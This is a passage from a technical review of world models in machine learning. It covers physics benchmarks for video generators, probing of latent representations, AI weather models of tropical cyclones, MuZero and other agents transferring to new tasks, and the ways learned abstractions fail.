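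The benchmark has 400 cases from mechanics, such as free fall, collisions and motion down a ramp. The first frame of each carries labels for quantities like mass and initial velocity. In five separate tests, the model must copy the labels, isolate the relevant objects, choose the right formula from four options, show the scene at a given later time, and produce the full motion. The researchers ran 11 models three times on every test. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are based partly on comparison with the correct motion and partly on an AI judge's verdict.

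| Test | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the labels | 0.597 | 0.408 | 0.921 |
| Isolating the objects | 0.490 | 0.357 | 0.719 |
| Choosing the formula | 0.478 | 0.325 | 0.824 |
| Showing a later moment | 0.485 | 0.316 | 0.651 |
| Producing the motion | 0.315 | 0.160 | 0.406 |
| Average | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.704 |

Seedance 2.0 was the best of the five video generators. GPT Image 2 makes still images, so in the motion test it produced a few key frames instead of a full video. It usually chose the right formula but was much worse at showing what the formula implies over time, so the ability to identify a written law evidently doesn't ensure that a model's pictures obey it.

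Seedance 2.0 scored even lower on cases that chain several laws together, such as a ball that rolls down a ramp and then flies through the air. It scored 0.389 on these, compared with between 0.450 and 0.510 on cases governed by a single law.

The averages partly measure skills other than physics, because the models have to write their answers inside a picture. One video generator scored 0.923 for copying labels and 0.001 for choosing a formula, which may mean it couldn't follow the instructions for choosing a formula. The motion test is the closest to ordinary video prediction, and all five video generators got their lowest or second-lowest score on it.

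In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) used real accidents instead of mechanics problems. They collected 1,487 clips of people falling, spilling things or making mistakes while cooking, and marked the moment in each when the accident became unavoidable. They gave a generator the video only up to that moment and had it generate the rest. For some of the clips, people judged whether the generated continuation showed the same event as the real one.

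The researchers also tried adding a written warning that something was about to go wrong. A separate AI system wrote the warning after seeing only the part of the clip before the accident.

| Generator | Same event, no warning | Same event, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

Without a warning, the generators tended to continue with something routine. For example, a child who had begun to stumble might keep running. Most videos of running children don't end in a fall, so a generator that follows the statistics of its training data will usually be right, but it will miss the fall in this case.

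The result for Wan-2.7 suggests that it could depict many of the accidents but didn't infer them from the images, though the figure is uncertain (95% interval 46.3% to 77.8%). An automated judge found almost no improvement for Wan-2.7, but the judge's verdicts agreed poorly with people's. A generator can also miss an accident without getting the physics wrong. Cosmos3-Super bases its continuation on only the last fifth of a second before the accident, which may not show how fast someone is losing their balance.

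### Physical quantities inside latents

To test a model that predicts latents, researchers have to examine the latents themselves. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation called PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The objects look identical but differ in mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$. An object's velocity $\mathbf v$ follows

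$$m\dot{\mathbf v}=k\,d^{3/2}\,\mathbf n-\gamma m\mathbf v+\mathbf f_w,$$

where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object, $\mathbf n$ is the direction of contact and $\mathbf f_w$ is the force from any wall. Stiffness mainly affects how sharply the contact force peaks and barely changes the object's motion, so a camera reveals little about it.

The researchers trained joint-embedding models that differed only in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. Every model also predicted its own future latents. The table gives the $R^2$ of the best linear formula for recovering stiffness from the model's internal state. (Negative values are worse than always guessing the average.)

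| Sensors the model received | Sensors it had to predict | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | −0.03 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | None | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.43 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.50 |

Stiffness became recoverable when a model had to predict the touch readings, even if it received only images. Receiving the readings as input was not enough. A network trained specifically to estimate stiffness from the touch readings reached 0.78, so the sensors contained more information about stiffness than any of the models made accessible.

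Tan and colleagues explain this through the training loss. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given what the model represents, so representing a quantity lowers the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness hardly changes how future images look but does change the expected peak in the touch readings. Similarly, an object's velocity barely affects the next frame but strongly affects the frame sixteen steps later. When they had a model predict 4 and 16 steps ahead as well as one, its latents represented position and velocity much more accurately.

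Recordings of real robots gave an even clearer result. Training on a task that didn't need force made information about force much harder to recover. When a network with random weights received images and force readings, the current force could be recovered from its output with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict only future latents, the $R^2$ fell to −0.16. When it also had to predict force and the position of the robot's hand, the $R^2$ was 0.88.

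Finding a quantity in a model's latent doesn't prove that the model uses it correctly. Extra training targets made drag easy to recover from one PokeWorld model, almost perfectly when an object was gliding freely. Yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. Drag was harder to recover from another model, but its predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate. This also limits what we can conclude from the force recovered in the orbit experiments, because Liu and colleagues used the same kind of linear formula.

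A theoretical result identifies conditions under which latent prediction does recover the true variables. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study the method that keeps latents close to an evenly spread Gaussian. They suppose that hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints, produce the images, and that from one moment to the next

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

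where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over. Subject to that Gaussian condition, the training brings the latents of successive images as close together as possible.

The proof splits each latent number into parts that are linear, quadratic, cubic and so on in the true variables. A part of degree $n$ has a correlation of $\rho^n$ with itself at the next moment. If $\rho=0.9$, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part. Any nonlinear part therefore makes successive latents less alike and raises the loss. The latent with the lowest loss is therefore linear, and the Gaussian condition then forces it to equal the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

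A rotation can mix variables, so one latent number might be 0.6 times the first joint angle plus 0.8 times the second. This doesn't harm planning that depends only on distances, but the mixture must be undone before a single joint angle can be read off. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method intended to recover each variable separately.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds whose variables change independently with added noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. They illustrated this with images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear formula recovered them with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95. When they used recordings of the same arm following a learned policy, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the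 distribution. But a working robot seldom moves its joints at random, so recordings of useful behavior may often be poor data for recovering the underlying variables.

Like the earlier proof about Gaussian latents, the theorem doesn't show which variables are worth keeping, and it can't help recover a quantity like stiffness when the images contain little information about it.

### Weather models and the strongest storms

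Weather forecasting is another test of this question, on a system whose physical laws are well understood. Conventional forecasts simulate the atmosphere from equations for its motion and heat. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and conventional forecasts of tropical cyclones. The conventional forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs an ensemble of many slightly different simulations to show the range of possible outcomes. The AI models also produce ensembles. For each storm, the researchers measured how much probability an ensemble gave to places near the storm's real position.

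Google DeepMind's FGN did better than the conventional ensemble for about 90% of the 41 qualifying storms from 2025. GenCast, an earlier AI model, did so for 78%. FGN was also more accurate about where the strongest winds and lowest pressures would occur.

Both AI models made the storms too weak, with peak winds clearly below those in the reference data at short and medium range, whereas the conventional ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Cyclone winds are also too weak in the data used for most of the models' training, and their storms were similar in strength to those in that data even after further training on a more accurate source. This suggests that the models inherited the error, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove this.

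The models still reproduced an important physical relationship in real cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower pressure at the center. The researchers correlated the ranks of the predicted winds and pressures rather than their values, which removes the effect of storms that are too weak overall. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

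FGN's result is surprising because its training loss scores each variable at each location separately. The result shows that a model can learn a physical relationship between wind and pressure even when the loss doesn't directly reward realistic combinations of the two. Chalumeau and colleagues leave open how much of this comes from the loss and how much from the structure of the network. They also point out that reproducing the relationship doesn't show that the model has learned the mechanism behind it.

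The weak winds can be at least partly corrected. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) added a simple correction to the output of another AI weather model. The corrected forecasts of maximum wind and minimum pressure were competitive with the best operational systems from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. A user who needs maximum wind speed can therefore get a competitive forecast without a model that represents every gust.

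A correction learned from past storms may not hold for a storm stronger than any of them. The laws of physics also apply to such a storm, so it is a good test of whether a model has learned something equally general. In 2025, Sun and colleagues examined whether AI models can predict "gray swan" cyclones, which lie outside the range of their training data. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking weather and found the physics-based ones more accurate. According to Chalumeau and colleagues, such results raised the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions that their training data represents well.

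Much of that evidence comes from single-forecast models rather than newer ensembles like FGN. But FGN's success in 2025 doesn't resolve the concern, because the researchers selected storms that reached hurricane strength, not storms that broke records.

Test cases beyond the historical record are hard to find. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) creates them by making small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes. One altered version of Hurricane Fiona took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms are useful for emergency planning, but they come from a weather model, so they can't show how accurately that model would predict a real storm of the same strength.

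## Which models transfer to new tasks?

A learned model may have to transfer to unfamiliar conditions or to a new task. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) calls the first procedural generalization, where the layout or appearance changes but the underlying rules and rewards stay the same. It calls the second task generalization, where the reward changes but the environment stays the same. Forecasting the path and strength of a storm stronger than any on record is like the first kind, because the storm is outside the weather model's training data but the quantities to predict are the same.

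In the four-fact room example, moving the robot to a room that differs only in its dark wallpaper tests procedural generalization, and asking it to leave the room dark tests task generalization. A model that keeps only the robot's position and the door handles the new wallpaper perfectly but can't represent the new task. If the argument for task-relevant abstraction is right, such models should do well in new layouts and badly with new rewards.

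### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues tested transfer in MuZero, which is trained to predict only rewards, values and choices of moves. To test it on new layouts, they used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played new levels.

The researchers also trained versions of MuZero with one of three additional losses. The first required the latent to reconstruct the image. The second was contrastive and required the model to distinguish observations that actually came next from unrelated ones. The third was self-predictive and required the model to predict its own future latents, much as a JEPA does. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action directly, with the same network design and method of reusing past experience as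 MuZero. Scores run from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible in each game.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, with a model it trains but doesn't plan with | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

MuZero without the added losses slightly beat the best earlier methods, which had trained on 200 million frames. The argument for task-relevant abstraction gives no reason to expect those losses to help, since they train the model to represent more than the reward requires.

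To see what the extra losses had changed, the researchers trained a decoder to turn latents back into pictures, without letting it influence the latents. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latents encoded the character's exact position in the current frame, but its predictions of later frames did not. With the reconstruction loss, the predictions also included the exact position. The character's position matters to the game, so ordinary MuZero had failed to learn something its task required. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex, varied environments, rewards alone may be too weak a signal to teach even the dynamics that the task needs.

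A model that keeps only what the task needs may be sufficient, but training on the task alone may be a poor way to get one. The Procgen results are stronger evidence against that training method than against the abstraction. They also suggest that predicting latents works better than reconstructing pixels, since both latent losses helped about twice as much as reconstruction.

The added losses helped a great deal when training included 100 or more different levels, but barely helped with only 10.

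To test transfer to new rewards, the researchers used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents trained on 10 or 45 of the tasks and then attempted others, first without practice and then after 10 million steps of practice.

| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
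| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Without practice, every agent did far worse on new tasks than on old ones, and reconstruction made almost no difference. Agents trained on earlier tasks learned new ones faster than agents starting from scratch. Reconstruction didn't speed up this learning, but the agents that used it finished with somewhat higher success rates.

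The test doesn't establish that a richer model is useless for new rewards, because nobody told the agents what the new task was. Even a robot that knows all sixteen states of the room, and every transition between them, has to find out which states are rewarded when the reward changes. Anand and colleagues suspect that this search for the reward, and not the model, may be the main obstacle.

They also offer two explanations that concern the model itself. It was trained on data from agents pursuing the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere, and its losses may have given too much weight to features that mattered for those tasks. If so, they write, value-equivalent models may be "poorly suited to task generalization".

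### Why MuZero's errors stay hidden

A new reward usually calls for a new policy, so it matters how accurately a model can evaluate policies it wasn't trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 80 MuZero agents in three deterministic environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled state, it compared the predicted and true total reward for every possible sequence of four or eight actions.

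The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the errors were. In the first two environments, a model from early in training was also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. The earlier inequality linking MuZero's loss to value equivalence covered only the current policy, and these measurements show that this restriction matters in practice.

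MuZero plays well despite these errors because of how it searches. At each point in the search, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value so far, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability the policy network gives it. $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, $n_a$ is the number that took action $a$, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. After 100 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of $1.25\times0.01\times10=0.125$. If the network gave three actions equal probability, the bonus would be about 4.2. The search therefore spends little time on actions the agent rarely takes, which are the ones its model gets wrong.

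To see how the model performed without this protection, He and colleagues gave every action the same probability. They also removed the value network from the search, so that the result depended on the model. In the pole-balancing task, this search worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. In the other two environments, it failed completely.

The researchers kept the reward fixed throughout, so they did not test transfer to new tasks, and what follows is an inference. A robot trained on the first task in the room almost never shuts the door after opening it. If a new task rewards a shut door, the planner has to rely on the least-trained part of the model, and the old policy steers the search away from that part. Agents with added losses might do better. He and colleagues expect that richer training signals could help a model generalize when data is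 scarce, but they tested only the standard version.

### Selecting from general visual features

Instead of learning everything from one set of tasks, a world model can start with an encoder trained on a huge variety of images and keep only part of what it represents. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TC-WM that does this. A frozen encoder, DINOv2, turns each camera image into general visual features, which record textures and lighting as well as the positions of objects. TC-WM combines these features with the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper state, and compresses the result into a smaller latent.

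With some details omitted, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lVert\hat b_{t+1}-b_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2\lVert\hat x_t-x_t\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the latent, $b$ the body readings and $x$ the features before compression. The first two terms reward accurate prediction of the next latent and the next body readings. The alignment term ties one part of the latent to the body readings by pulling matching pairs together and pushing others apart. The last term requires the latent to rebuild the features, though not the image itself.

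The researchers call their method "task-centric" in an unusual sense, since it needs no rewards. The body readings determine what counts as relevant, and they don't include the position of an object on the table. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the aligned part of the latent recovers the physical variables that determine the body readings, up to a simple linear transformation. So information about a can that the robot must pick up has to be stored in the rest of the latent, where the guarantee is weaker.

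In experiments on lifting a cube, removing the last term of the loss caused the latent to collapse and planning to fail. When the terms for body readings were removed instead, the robot succeeded less often, even though the predicted images looked about as good.

Fu and colleagues compared TC-WM with four other world models in nine simulated environments, including mazes, running robots and a robot arm. Each method learned from the same recordings on one graphics processor. TC-WM matched the strongest competitor on the simpler planning tasks. It was the only method to beat DINO-WM, which predicts the full set of DINOv2 features, on all three robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Its predicted images were worse than those of other methods in some of the visually complex environments, but this loss of detail didn't prevent good planning.

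This is good evidence that general features contain more than a planner needs. But the researchers trained and tested each model in the same environment, so it isn't evidence about new tasks. It is also weak evidence about value equivalence, even though MuZero was one of the models compared. The recordings had no usable rewards, so the researchers switched off MuZero's reward and value predictions, the part of its training that makes a model value equivalent, and trained it to copy the recorded actions instead.

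*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) addresses biased data, the other problem Anand and colleagues identified. Its agent probes the environment to expose hidden factors that matter for control, following a curriculum that adapts as it learns. The world model then compresses this experience into a minimal latent representation. The paper reports better generalization to new skills, new combinations of skills and objects, and unseen tasks in simulated control and robot manipulation. The method changes both the data and the representation, so a gain over earlier systems could come from either.

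### When familiar objects behave differently

Some changes fit neither kind of transfer. The goals may stay the same while the objects behave differently, for example if the switch by the door now worked the lamp. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model designed for this situation, which separates what an object does from which object does it.

RoleWorld is a system for agents built on language models. A strong teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, studies up to five episodes in an original world and writes a library of roles and rules. One role is a source provider, an object that yields a resource to anyone with the right tool. The resource and the tool are parameters, so if trees yield wood in the original world and coal in a new one, only a parameter has to change. If an object stops yielding anything, its role has to change, but the rule about source providers still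 holds for other objects.

In the new world, the teacher is absent and the rules are fixed. The program keeps several hypotheses, $H$, about which object has which role and parameters, and updates their probabilities after each action:

$$P_t(H)\propto P_{t-1}(H)\cdot P(\text{observed result}\mid H).$$

Suppose two hypotheses, that a bush always gives food and that it gives food half the time, each start at a probability of 0.5. If the bush gives food once, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.67, and after a second success it rises to 0.8. When no current hypothesis explains a result, the program searches for new parameter values first, and reconsiders the object's role only if that isn't enough. The agent can also take an action as a test when uncertainty affects its next decision.

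Xiao and colleagues tested this on MARS, a survival game with 22 achievements. It has an original world and seven altered versions, where, for example, cows are hostile or stone yields diamonds. The table shows the average reward across the altered worlds, with two language models choosing the actions.

| Method | Where it learned beforehand | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleWorld | Original world | 6.5 | 8.1 |
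| WorldCoder | Original world | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| IFR | Each altered world | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| WALL-E | Each altered world | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| PoE-World | Each altered world | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ReAct | Nowhere | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The fairest comparison is with WorldCoder, which writes its world model as a computer program. RoleWorld and WorldCoder both learned in the original world, with the same episode limit and teacher model, and then entered the altered worlds without further preparation. IFR, WALL-E and PoE-World had five practice episodes in each altered world, but they had to work out its rules with the same language model that chose the actions. In the first column, that model had only 8 billion parameters, while RoleWorld's rules came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The second column reduces this imbalance, and RoleWorld's lead over IFR shrinks to 1.3 points there.

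In further tests with Qwen3-8B, RoleWorld's average reward fell from 6.5 to 4.9 when the researchers stopped it from updating its roles and parameters. Most of what it had learned about the original world was evidently still useful. Updating made the biggest difference in the world that changed only which resources and tools each achievement depends on. The reward there was 0.9 without updates, 1.4 when only the parameters could change, and 6.8 when the roles could change too.

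Replacing the language model with a hand-written planner, while keeping the same roles and the same way of updating them, raised the average from 6.5 to 12.2. Much of RoleWorld's shortfall therefore came from how the agent used its model, not from the model itself. Meta-World scores also depend on both the model and how the agent uses it, which is a reason to be careful with any transfer score based only on an agent's success.

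Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by checking the model directly. They took a correct model of the original world, with 30 role assignments and 110 parameter values, and corrupted it. When 90% of the roles were wrong, the program recovered all of them within 100 interactions. When 90% of the parameter values were wrong, it had only about two-thirds of them right after 300 interactions, although its average prediction error had fallen from about 51% to 15%. This is probably because an object in the wrong role produces obviously wrong predictions, while a wrong parameter value may affect predictions only under particular conditions.

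The library limits what can transfer, because RoleWorld can reassign roles but can't invent new ones after leaving the original world. If the altered worlds had contained magnets, but nothing in the original world had attracted anything at a distance, no reassignment would have described the magnets correctly.

### Describing states by what they lead to

RoleWorld's roles carry over because they describe what objects do. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to whole states, in research that they carried out between 2018 and 2021. They begin with a list of outcomes, which are events that can affect the reward in any of a family of tasks. In a simple maze, the outcomes might be stepping on a green tile and stepping on a red one. Each task gives them its own weights, $w$, so that

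$$r(s,a,s')=\sigma(s,a,s')^{\top}w,$$

where $\sigma$ records which outcomes occurred. One maze might have weights of 10 for green and −10 for red, and another 10 and −1.

The method describes each state by the outcomes that every possible sequence of actions would produce from there. Two states in different mazes count as the same if these outcomes match, even if the states look nothing alike. In the room, we could track two outcomes, "the robot is on the right with the door open" and "the lamp is on". The sixteen states then merge into eight, which serve every task that we can express by weighting the two outcomes. For example, a negative weight on the lamp outcome gives the task of leaving the room dark. Neither outcome involves the wallpaper, so no weighting can produce a task about it.

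The researchers used every sequence of up to six moves in their own family of small mazes. With four possible moves, there are $4+16+\dots+4{,}096=5{,}460$ such sequences. The states of all the mazes merged into 370 abstract states, and longer sequences didn't separate any more states. Looking only three moves ahead requires 84 sequences and gives 217 abstract states.

Having fewer abstract states helps transfer in one way, because whatever the agent learns about one of them applies in more places. But some of the merged states may require different actions. Vereecken and colleagues proved that one abstraction can permit a better policy than another only if it separates two states that the other merges, and treats them differently.

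One way to transfer skills between tasks is to use a short-sighted description of the state only inside each skill. Two mazes with goals in different places may have no abstract state in common when the agent looks far ahead. But if both contain a vertical corridor, the agent needs to look only a few moves ahead to walk up it, so the same skill works in both. The agent still sees the full state when it chooses a skill. Huang and colleagues proposed the reverse for driving to the store, where the planner uses the rough description and the skill handles the detail. Both arrangements can work because the detail is available for the decisions that depend on it.

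In the experiments, skills extracted from demonstrations in some mazes considerably sped up learning in new ones. However, an oracle with perfect knowledge of each maze supplied the predicted outcomes. The experiments therefore show what an agent could do with such predictions, but not whether it could learn to make them. An agent in an unfamiliar maze would have to explore before it could tell which abstract state it was in.

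### What the comparisons hold equal

These studies differ so much in design that their scores can't be ranked against each other. The table shows what each comparison controls for.

| Comparison | What is new in the test | What the methods share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, Procgen | Levels from the same generators | Amount of experience, main network | The added losses and the parts they need |
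| Anand and colleagues, Meta-World | The reward | Amount of experience, main network | Success also depends on guessing the task |
| Fu and colleagues, TC-WM | Almost nothing | Recordings, type of processor | Network designs; MuZero has no rewards |
| Xiao and colleagues, against WorldCoder | How objects behave | Limit on episodes, language models | The form of the model and the guidance for using it |
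| Xiao and colleagues, against IFR, WALL-E and PoE-World | How objects behave | Language model that chooses actions | Where each method learned, and which model taught it |

None of the tests uses tasks very different from those in training. Procgen's unseen levels come from the same generators as the training levels. Meta-World's new tasks involve the same kinds of objects as the old ones, and the altered MARS worlds keep the same objects and achievements.

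Within these limits, the evidence most favors the third position, which is to look for structure shared across tasks. Latent prediction did best in the most carefully controlled comparison, and RoleWorld's reusable roles beat a program that had learned under the same conditions. For new rewards, the most direct evidence is still the earlier experiment with causal dynamics learning, in which researchers froze a model and trained only a reward predictor for each new task. That design avoids the main weakness of the Meta-World test, but the researchers had to supply a list of named variables. ExoPredicator's tests with more objects and harder goals also support this position, though again within one environment at a time.

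The results are mixed for detailed physical modelling. Reconstruction improved MuZero's performance on unseen levels, so training on detail can help even when the detail isn't needed later. But predicting latents helped more, and TC-WM planned well after discarding much of the detail. None of these comparisons covers the case that matters most to supporters of detail, where a new task depends on something that seemed irrelevant during training.

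Agents with models trained only on rewards did better than agents with no model, both on new levels and in first attempts at new Meta-World tasks. But measurements by He and colleagues give a specific reason to expect problems when the best policy changes.

RoleWorld's tests during play give some support to the fourth position. Without the instructions to check uncertain facts when they mattered, its average reward fell from 6.5 to 3.6. This was lower than the 4.9 it earned with no updating, so an agent that revises its model during a task may need to choose its evidence deliberately.

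In all these studies, the designers knew what kind of test was coming and could choose losses, roles or outcomes to suit it. Benchmarks such as WorldTest and AutumnBench remove this advantage by revealing the questions only after the learner has built its model. In the room example, such a test might let the robot explore for an hour without reward, and only then ask it to leave the room dark, predict what happens if someone shuts the door, or say what color the wallpaper was.

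A model trained only on rewards would have nothing to learn from during that hour. The ranking of the others would depend on which questions came up and how much each could learn accurately in the time.

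## How abstractions fail

A test whose questions are revealed only at the end can show that a model failed, but not why. Different failures need different repairs. For example, a model that omits velocity needs another variable, whereas one whose planner exploits small errors in the model may need a different kind of search. Several of these failures also affect models that keep far more detail.

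### A missing variable that affects the future

Suppose a ball is at 5 m and is equally likely to be moving at plus or minus 1 m/s, so that a second later it will be at 6 m or 4 m. A model that keeps only the ball's current position must make the same prediction in both cases. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 5 m, which is always 1 m off. More data or a larger network can't reduce this error, but also keeping the ball's position from one second earlier removes it, because a ball that moved from 4 m to 5 m in the last second will reach 6 m in the next.

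Position alone isn't Markov here, and neither was the Othello networks' grouping of boards by their legal moves. To test for this failure, researchers can train a second predictor that also receives earlier observations. If it predicts better, the original description lacks information that the history contains.

*Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) studies this problem in JEPA world models that encode one image at a time. It proves that no encoder, even one that preserves every pixel, can recover velocity from a single sharp image unless the positions determine it.

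One test uses pairs of situations with the same positions but opposite velocities. The two images in each pair are identical, so a model that sees only the current image must predict the same future for both. The test divides the distance between the two predicted futures by the distance between the real ones. For single-image models, this ratio was exactly 0 in all six combinations of environment and network.

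The researchers also examined the released LeWorldModel networks on four benchmarks. Linear formulas recovered position from the latents with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, but recovered velocity no better than chance, even when given three successive latents. The proof does not predict this failure with three latents, since a series of positions reveals velocity. By contrast, *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for LeWorldModel on Push-T, the block-pushing task, the agent's movement could be recovered from the difference between two successive latents with a correlation of 0.95. Part of the disagreement may arise because the first study measured velocity at an instant and the second measured movement between images. The limit on single images is certain, but it is less clear how much a sequence of latents reveals about motion.

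A world model that doesn't represent velocity loses little in tasks where objects stop almost as soon as they are no longer pushed. The standard version of Push-T is such a task, because it damps motion as strongly as its physics engine allows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built three environments in which momentum matters: a free-moving ball, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The agent had to reach a goal and stop there. A single image of the goal can't specify this task, because it looks the same whether the object is at rest or passing through at speed.

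TI-JEPA, the proposed fix, computes one part of the latent from the current image and another from the differences between the last three images, and it has to predict both. When the agents could replan along the way, those using TI-JEPA finished closer to the goal than those using a single-image model, by 23% with the ball, 55% with the pendulum and 64% with the cart.

A stricter baseline is an ordinary model whose predictor receives three images, as LeWorldModel's does. That model finished closer to the goal than TI-JEPA with the ball (0.234 against 0.276) and the pendulum (0.153 against 0.175), but farther away with the cart (0.240 against 0.175). Supplying recent images therefore fixes much of the failure, and a separate motion code helps in some systems. On Push-T, which has real contact physics, no version moved the block more than a few pixels, so the planning results cover only the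 three purpose-built environments.

### Extra training targets

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, found that LeWorldModel's latents also contain almost no information about which way the robot's gripper is facing. The correlation between the recovered and true angles was at most 0.11. Their version, PSG-JEPA, adds two targets during training. One small network estimates the robot's joint angles and gripper pose from each latent. Another takes two latents up to three steps apart and estimates how far the joints turned in between. The researchers discard both networks after training, so planning takes no extra computation.

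The correlation for the gripper's direction rose to 0.98. With a planner that had trained only briefly, success at moving a cube rose from 80.7% to 95.0%. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%. Removing the target for joint movement reduced success with the cube to 81.3%, while removing the target for the robot's current state reduced it only to 93.3%, so information about change accounted for most of the gain in planning. That planner learned to choose actions directly from the latents without using the model's predictions, but the predictions also improved, with the error 30 steps ahead falling by 67% on the cube task.

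Delta-JEPA adds a single target, inferring the robot's action from the difference between two successive latents. This also prevents collapse, because if every image had the same latent, the difference would always be zero and would contain no information about the action. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Delta-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 74.9 | 100.0 |
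| Reacher | 79.9 | 81.3 |
| Push-T | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| Cube | 64.1 | 79.3 |

When the action decoder received both latents instead of their difference, success on Push-T fell to 76.5%. The researchers suggest that the second latent can then carry hints about the action without representing the movement itself.

The extra target also changed what the latents kept. On Push-T, a linear formula recovered the agent's position slightly better than it did from LeWorldModel's latents, but the correlation for the block's position fell from 0.98 to 0.93, even though the task is to move the block. On the cube task, the correlation for the cube's position rose from 0.77 to 0.98. An extra target can therefore weaken a variable it doesn't cover. Both methods encode single images, so they can make changes between latents easier to read but can't put velocity into any one latent.

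### A question the model can't represent

The four-class model of the room, which keeps only the robot's position and the door, is Markov and predicts both facts perfectly. It fails when the designer tells the robot to leave with the lamp off. Suppose the new task gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the lamp off. Half the states in each class have the lamp off, so the best estimate of the reward is 0.5 in every class, and the average squared error stays at 0.25 however much the robot learns. The eight-state model, which includes the lamp, handles this task. But it fails if the robot must stand against light wallpaper, because it does not distinguish rooms with light wallpaper from rooms with dark wallpaper.

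The model's prediction error doesn't show whether the abstraction has left out information that a new reward depends on, because the model can still predict its own variables perfectly. A better test is to collect situations labelled with the new reward, then try to predict that reward from the latent and, separately, from the original observations. If only the original observations work, the latent is missing information the task needs.

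More detail protects against this failure, although the sixteen-state model would still fail at a task about a fifth fact, such as whether the window is locked. Building the abstraction for a range of expected tasks also offers protection, with less detail. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes abstractions that merge two states if they are interchangeable in nearly all tasks drawn from a probability distribution. Suppose 3% of tasks involve the lamp. If the designer merges states that are interchangeable in at least 95% of tasks, the abstraction will drop the lamp and the robot will fail at that 3%. Raising the threshold to 99% would keep the lamp in the model.

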